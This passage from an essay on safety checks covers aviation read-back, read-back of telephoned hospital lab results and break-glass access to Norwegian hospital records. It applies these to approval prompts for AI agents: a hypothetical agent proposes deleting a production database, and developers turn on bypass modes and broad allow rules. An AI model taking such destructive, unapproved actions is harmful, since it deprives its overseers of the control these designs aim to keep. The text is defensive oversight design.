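Pointing-and-calling has no listener except the person who does it, or a colleague who happens to be nearby. Read-back adds a listener who knows the correct answer. Suppose a controller tells a pilot to climb to 8,000 feet, and the pilot hears 9,000:

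1. The pilot answers with the instruction and the aircraft's call sign: "Climb to nine thousand."
2. The controller compares this with the instruction and hears the difference.
3. The controller corrects it, and the pilot repeats the corrected height.

If the pilot had answered only "roger", the misunderstanding would have gone uncorrected, because the pilot would have said the same word whichever number they heard. International rules therefore require pilots to repeat safety-critical instructions such as heights, headings and permission to enter a runway.

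Kim Cardosi, a US government researcher, analysed recordings of controllers and pilots in the early 1990s and found errors in fewer than 1% of read-backs. Controllers corrected most of these errors, but not all. Aviation specialists call the failure to notice a wrong read-back a hearback error. Controllers expect to hear the number they have just said, so they face the same difficulty as nurses who double-check a dose after hearing the answer.

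The error rates of the two stages multiply. If pilots read back one instruction in 100 incorrectly and controllers missed one in ten of those errors, one instruction in 1,000 would go wrong unnoticed. If controllers missed four in ten, four in 1,000 would. Somebody else, such as the controller watching the aircraft's height on radar, may still catch the error later.

A correct read-back can also fail to reveal a larger misunderstanding. At Tenerife in March 1977, the crew of a KLM jumbo jet received instructions about the route to fly after take-off, but not permission to take off. The co-pilot repeated the route and added that they were "now at take-off". The controller took this to mean that the plane was waiting on the runway, but its captain had already begun to accelerate. Radio interference garbled the controller's next message, which told the crew to wait. The plane hit another jumbo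 jet on the runway, and 583 people died.

The read-back covered the route, which the crew had understood, but the captain wrongly believed they had permission to leave. Aviation authorities afterwards reserved the word "take-off" for giving or cancelling that permission. Similarly, a developer might correctly repeat the name of a volume without realising that deleting it also deletes its backups.

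### Read-back for telephoned laboratory results

Hospitals use read-back when a laboratory phones a ward with an urgent result. The Joint Commission requires the person who takes the call to write down the result and read it back. Joan Barenfanger and colleagues reported in 2004 that read-back exposed errors in 29 of 822 laboratory calls (3.5%).

That is several times the rate in Cardosi's recordings, but the two aren't directly comparable because the first is errors per phone call, which may include a patient's name, a test and a value, and Cardosi's is errors per read-back. Pilots and controllers also use a fixed vocabulary and practise it all day, while a nurse may take only a few such calls in a shift. Neither figure includes errors that the listener failed to hear, unless somebody checks a recording.

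The hospital figure shows why read-back can be worth the time even without a high error rate. If read-back finds errors in 3.5% of calls, staff repeat about 28 results to catch one error, compared with nearly 1,300 identity screens for each wrong-patient order prevented in Green's study. Read-back is also used only in calls about urgent results, so it doesn't interrupt most of a nurse's work.

### Producing the content

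These procedures, like typing a patient's identifiers, require a response that depends on the information being checked. A person can press "yes" without knowing what the question was, but can't say "Limit 65" without reading the sign or guessing. A wrong answer also lets somebody else notice the error, whereas pressing a confirm button looks the same whether or not the person understood the request.

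People can retype or repeat something without judging whether it is right. In Bravo-Lillo's experiment, some people retyped a misspelled publisher's name and installed the software, even though they recognised the name afterwards. A pilot can likewise read back a dangerous instruction perfectly. Read-back can only catch a wrong instruction if saying it aloud makes the pilot or controller reconsider it, or if someone else on the frequency notices the mistake.

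The act itself can become automatic too. In a student thesis, *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響*, Kajita (2017) found that pointing and calling still reduced errors when people had to hurry. However, a second experiment suggested that people under time pressure rushed through the steps and gave the pointing itself little attention. This may not matter if pointing still directs their eyes to the right place, but it would weaken the check if they pointed before finding the target or said "good" before deciding.

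Shinohara and colleagues report that the procedure can also fail when staff have to point at a great many signals. The checks take so long that people become tired and rushed, which can cause new errors. An approver who had to describe each of an agent's hundred commands would have the same problem.

### Read-back for an agent's action

Read-back for agents would require the approver to state the target and effect of an action before a confirm button appeared. Suppose the agent from the first section, which has been asked to clear out old test data, proposes to delete the production database. The exchange could work like this:

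1. The hosting service pauses the deletion and asks the developer which environment the database belongs to and what the deletion will remove.
2. The developer answers, "Test, last month's trial data."
3. The service compares this with its own records, finds that the database belongs to production and keeps the deletion on hold.
4. It tells the developer that the answer doesn't match, and shows the database's name, its latest activity and its newest backup.
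5. The developer either refuses or starts again. A second mismatch sends the request to a colleague.

The service checks the developer's answer, as a controller checks a read-back, but it compares the developer's belief with what will happen. This could catch a mistaken judgment that an ordinary typed confirmation would miss, because a developer who thinks "customers-2" is the test copy can still type the name correctly.

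The prompt should ask its question before showing the answer, so that the developer has to commit to an expectation. If it displayed "production" beside the answer box, a hurried developer could copy it, as the clinicians at St Barnabas could copy a patient's initials from the open record. A developer who doesn't know which database the agent has chosen would have to find out before answering, and the prompt should make that easy, for instance with a link to the service's own page. It should still remove the details before the developer answers.

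After a mismatch, the developer has seen the correct answer and can enter it on the second attempt. A thoughtful developer will refuse instead. The service could stop a careless one by requiring a colleague's approval after the first mismatch, but typing errors would then send colleagues more requests.

A service can check an environment or a number of rows exactly, but a free-text description of the effect is harder to judge. It could instead offer a choice, such as whether the deletion will remove 200 rows, 20,000 or two million. Someone who picked at random would pass one time in three, but people would pick the answer they expected. That is more useful than a random guess, because an agent's error matters most when its effect differs from what the person expected. The question becomes useless if the answer is always "production", because people will learn to give it without looking.

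The answer must also come from the person, so the question should go to the developer's phone or another channel the agent can't use. Answering a colleague aloud would also work, and the colleague could ask why.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this design for approving agents' actions. In the closest studies, people retyped names or patient identifiers, but none had to state an action's effect in their own words. A company could add a read-back group to the approval-prompt experiment sketched earlier. The test should include dangerous commands with harmless-looking names, because saying what the command will do might work better there than copying its name.

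The time spent on read-backs depends almost entirely on how often the service requires them. If each took 20 seconds, a developer who faced 100 a day would spend more than half an hour on them and would probably turn them off. Read-backs for two deletions a week would take 40 seconds. A company that followed Sudo and Kiyohara's advice would remove a routine prompt whenever it added a read-back.

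## Emergency access to hospital records: when the exception becomes routine

A strict control sometimes refuses people who should get through, as the drug-interaction stop in Philadelphia did when it delayed treatment for four patients. Hospitals run the same risk when they restrict who can read a patient's record, so they give staff break-glass access, named after the pane that people smash to reach a fire alarm. A clinician can override the refusal at once and answer for it afterwards. Norwegian researchers found that staff at one hospital trust used such overrides about 550 times a day.

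### From refusal to review

Suppose an unconscious man arrives in an emergency department at night, and the doctor on duty needs to know which medicines he takes. Break-glass access could work like this:

1. The doctor tries to open the man's record. The system refuses, because it has no sign that the doctor is treating him.
2. The doctor chooses the emergency option and types a reason, such as "unconscious, need medication list".
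3. The system may ask for the doctor's password again. It then opens the record without waiting for anyone's approval.
4. The system logs the doctor's name, the patient, the time and the reason.
5. Someone later reads the entry and decides whether the doctor had good cause.

*A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a proposal for a card that patients would carry, lists the same essentials: a mandatory justification, automatic logging and a later review. Much depends on the review, because the system accepts any reason the doctor types, and having to type one deters only people who expect somebody to read it. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, say that hospitals must check emergency access for abuse and treat clear misuse as a data breach.

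### Why hospitals let people in when in doubt

Hystad's Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), compares hospitals with railway signalling, nuclear plants and banks. Most such systems refuse access in doubtful cases, but hospitals allow it because a wrong refusal can kill a patient. Helsetilsynet, a Norwegian health regulator, warns in its report on computer failures, *Appropriate patient treatment without ICT?*, that the risk of wrong treatment rises when emergency staff don't know a patient's history. A doctor who is refused access to a patient's record is in much the same position.

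Better rules would reduce wrong refusals but not end them, because hospitals usually grant access by job and department, while patients move between departments and their diagnoses change. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Røstad's doctoral thesis, concludes that clinicians need a way to bypass the rules in unexpected situations, and that in a crisis, access to information matters more than privacy.

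Privacy still matters because some staff snoop. Hystad cites a survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers in which 17.6% admitted having read a record at least once without a good professional reason, and 26.5% said a lack of access had stopped them from doing part of their job. The same rules can therefore be too loose for some purposes and too strict for others.

### Half the records

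*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital whose staff could override the access rules. It concluded that staff did so too often, and in too many parts of the hospital, for the overrides to count as exceptions. Yeng and colleagues cite a Norwegian study, apparently this one, in which staff had used an override to open about half of 100,000 records, and about 45% of users had used one.

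Røstad and Edsberg found that nobody could realistically check the log for misuse, because it was huge and most of the reasons were standard phrases or uninformative. The single word "treatment", for example, would fit almost every legitimate access, and a snooper could enter it too.

Later counts separate two kinds of override. The emergency override is for cases like the unconscious man. The general override is for staff who have an ordinary need that the rules didn't foresee, and they usually get in by choosing a reason from a list. DIPS, the largest supplier of records software to Norwegian hospitals, calls them "blue light" and "green light". Hystad gives figures for both:

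| Where and when | General override | Emergency override |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals in central Norway, one month (from Røstad's research) | 54,096 | 67 |
| Sørlandet Hospital, a trust in southern Norway, August and September 2013 | 33,397 | 180 |

At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, the general override accounted for about 15% of all the documents that staff opened.

The reasons that staff at Sørlandet chose show how little of this had to do with emergencies:

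| Reason chosen | Openings in two months | Share of all overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Enquiry from the patient's clinician | 6,733 | 20% |
| Follow-up work after treatment | 4,844 | 14% |
| Documents for public bodies, lawyers or insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
| Emergency | 180 | 0.5% |

Most of these overrides are for foreseeable office work. Based on Hystad's averages for each job, secretaries made roughly a third of them and doctors about a sixth.

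### What staff did with a tiresome override

Sørlandet had tried to reduce the need for overrides. In October 2012 it introduced a system that opens a record to staff when someone makes a decision about the patient's care, such as a referral or an appointment, and closes it when the need has passed. A simulation in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* had suggested that such a system would probably help. Nearly a year after the change, staff were still overriding the rules more than 16,000 times a month. Hystad counted overrides only after the change, so the earlier number may have been higher.

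Staff told the hospital that constant overrides were cumbersome. Partly for that reason, and partly to protect patients, the hospital gave them wider standing access than it had originally wanted. Developers who tire of an agent's prompts do something similar when they write a broad allow rule, except that here the hospital made the change for its staff. Widening access reduces the number of overrides without making it any more justified to open a given record.

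Some users also stopped thinking about the reasons they gave. About a third of the heaviest users at Rikshospitalet didn't consciously choose a reason from the list. A project there interviewed 17 frequent users, and about half called the override irritating, while the rest said you got used to it. Hystad asked a small panel of staff at Sørlandet how to improve the system, and one of their leading suggestions was a standard reason for every opening, which would make the logged reasons useless to reviewers.

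One of the panel's fairer complaints was that the list of reasons often lacked the real one, which forced honest staff to pick a false one. Røstad had found the same problem in central Norway and recommended adding six reasons. One covered cases where a registration error blocked staff from the record of a patient on their own ward.

### More openings than anyone can review

The time that reviewers need is easy to calculate:

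review time per day = openings per day × share that use an override × time per review

Suppose staff open 10,000 records a day, half of them through an override, and a reviewer needs five minutes to find out whether each override was proper. Reviewing them all would take about 417 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 50 people.

| What the hospital reviews | Openings per day | Review time per day |
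|---|---|---|
| Overrides, if half of 10,000 openings use one | 5,000 | 417 hours |
| Overrides, if 15% of 10,000 openings use one | 1,500 | 125 hours |
| All overrides at Sørlandet | 550 | 46 hours |
| Emergency overrides at Sørlandet | 3 | 15 minutes |

Five minutes is an assumption, but even at one minute each, the first row would take 83 hours a day.

Hospitals have mostly responded by checking a small random sample of entries, the records of well-known people, and cases where a patient asks who has looked at their record. Reviewing 1% of the 5,000 overrides would take about four hours a day, which one person could manage. But if an employee snooped once a month for a year, there would be only an 11% chance that a reviewer checked any of those openings, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the snooping.

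Random checks can still deter people who know about them. The *Checklist for systematic follow-ups of logs* from IMY, Sweden's privacy authority, starts by advising hospitals to tell staff that the checks happen and what the consequences of misuse can be. In Norway, the threat of being caught was not very credible. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's Auditor General, audited four hospital trusts in 2014–15 and found no systematic control of which records staff could open. At two of the four, staff had borrowed one another's logins, so a reviewer who found a suspicious entry might have questioned the wrong person.

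Logging also deters some staff from reading records they should read. In the survey of 395 staff, 5.1% said they had at least once left information unread because the system would log it, even though they should have read it. In another Norwegian survey, of 264 staff in Oslo, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that logging had affected them this way. The surveys don't show whether any patients were harmed as a result, but break-glass access exists to prevent such harm.

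### Letting software choose what people review

*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) proposes using software to search the hospital's data for a reason each record was opened, such as an appointment between the patient and the doctor who opened it, so that people review only the unexplained openings. The method could explain more than 94% of openings, according to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026).

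Even this leaves a lot to review at a large hospital. Fabbri and LeFevre report that the University of Michigan's health system collected more than 4 million log records in one week. If 6% of them had no explanation, reviewers would have 240,000 to check each week, which would take 20,000 hours at five minutes each. One visit to a record may create several log entries, so the real figure could be much lower, though probably still more than any review team could handle.

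Oslo University Hospital tested a stricter filter in a pilot that ended in 2012. Software scored about 7.3 million record openings by how far they departed from normal patterns. It gave 150 of them an especially high score, and managers followed up 29. Spending five minutes on each of the 150 would take 12.5 hours, so the method makes review possible, but it probably misses a great deal. Hystad compares the 29 cases with surveys in which between 13.6% and 17.6% of staff admitted to reading records without good reason. The surveys covered whole careers and the pilot only a limited period, but the gap is still wide. The hospital also tested only eight of the 17 suspicious patterns it had described.

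### Why the emergency override stayed rare

The emergency override remained an exception in both Norwegian counts, making up about one in 190 overrides at Sørlandet and one in 800 in central Norway. Reviewing all 67 of central Norway's cases that month, across eight hospitals, would have taken less than six hours at five minutes each.

It requires more from the user than the general override does. According to Hystad, the user usually has to explain why and re-enter a password, sees only part of the record, has to repeat the process for other parts, and loses access after a set time. Norway's information security code for health care also requires hospitals to follow up every use as a departure from normal procedure. In DIPS, the user has to write the reason in free text, and hospitals can decide who gets the function.

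These safeguards probably explain only part of the difference. Staff who needed a record for routine work could use the general override, which was easier, so they had no reason to declare an emergency. If a hospital removed the general override and kept the emergency one, the secretaries answering insurers' letters would presumably start declaring emergencies, and the 180 would soon become thousands. Oslo University Hospital instead decided to adopt DIPS without the emergency override.

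To keep emergency overrides rare, a hospital therefore has to cover routine needs in its ordinary rules. Røstad and Edsberg suggest using the log to do this. The few informative reasons they found pointed to ways of meeting the same needs without an override, and they thought hospitals could learn from better-structured logs how to reduce the rest. Although misuse may be hard to find in a log of 16,000 overrides a month, a hospital can easily see that a third of them come from one group doing one kind of work.

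A hospital can also limit what an override reveals. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a system that infers the type of emergency from the patient's condition and opens only the relevant part of the record. For the unconscious man, that might be his medicines and allergies but not his psychiatric notes. However, the software could infer the wrong emergency and hide information the doctor needs.

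### Emergency accounts for computer systems

Companies that run large computer systems need emergency access too, for example when an outage locks out the engineers who could fix it. Some keep a few powerful accounts for this. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues that accounts with permanent powers often help cause the incidents they are meant to solve, because an attacker who steals one can do anything. It proposes accounts that can only be used to request temporary access. Several authorised people have to approve the request, and the security team gets an urgent alert as soon as anyone uses the account.

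A second-approver rule requires another person's consent before access, whereas a hospital reviews the access afterwards. An engineer can usually spare ten minutes to wake a colleague, but a doctor with an unconscious patient often can't. The approvers may also be unreachable in a bad outage, particularly if the system they use to log in has failed. A company that relies on this design should rehearse it, because otherwise it may find out during an emergency that a password has expired or an approver has left.

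An alert on every use makes sense only if uses are rare. A security team can look into three alerts a day, but at 550 a day it would be like the Citigroup monitoring team that received 284 alerts about one share order and acted on none.

### What an agent's bypass lacks

The four features that separate an emergency override from a standing bypass are a stated reason, an alert to someone else, an expiry time and a review that people actually carry out. The switches that turn off an agent's approval prompts have few of them:

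| Feature | Hospital's emergency override | Hospital's general override | Agent's bypass mode or broad allow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | In the user's own words | Chosen from a list, often without thought | None required |
| Someone else finds out | Through a separate log | Through a separate log | Only if the company has set up its own monitoring |
| Expiry | After a set time | After a day, unless the user chooses longer | An allow rule lasts until somebody removes it |
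| Review | Required for every use | Too many for systematic review | Rare, because few developers keep the logs it would need |

A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in bypass mode, so that mode resembles the general override more than the emergency one. Reviewing those sessions would also be slow. If 40 developers each started five sessions a day and a quarter ran without prompts, the company would have 50 sessions a day to review. At five minutes each, that would take about four hours, and five minutes is too short to read the commands in a long session.

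A company could build an override for its agents that is reserved for emergencies. If a service fails at 3 a.m. while the second approver is asleep, the engineer declares an emergency on a phone, which the agent can't use, and types a reason. For one hour the agent can change the failed service, and nothing else, without a second approval. The system alerts the colleague on call immediately, and somebody reads the agent's log the next morning.

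Emergency access in hospitals is a limited model for AI agents because it covers reading records. A hospital that reviews access the next day can still discipline a snooper and warn the patient, but a next-day review can't restore a deleted database. An emergency override for agents should therefore lift the wait for approval but keep a hold on permanent deletion. Engineers dealing with an outage may need to restart a service or disconnect a storage volume at once, but they rarely need to destroy the data on it before morning.
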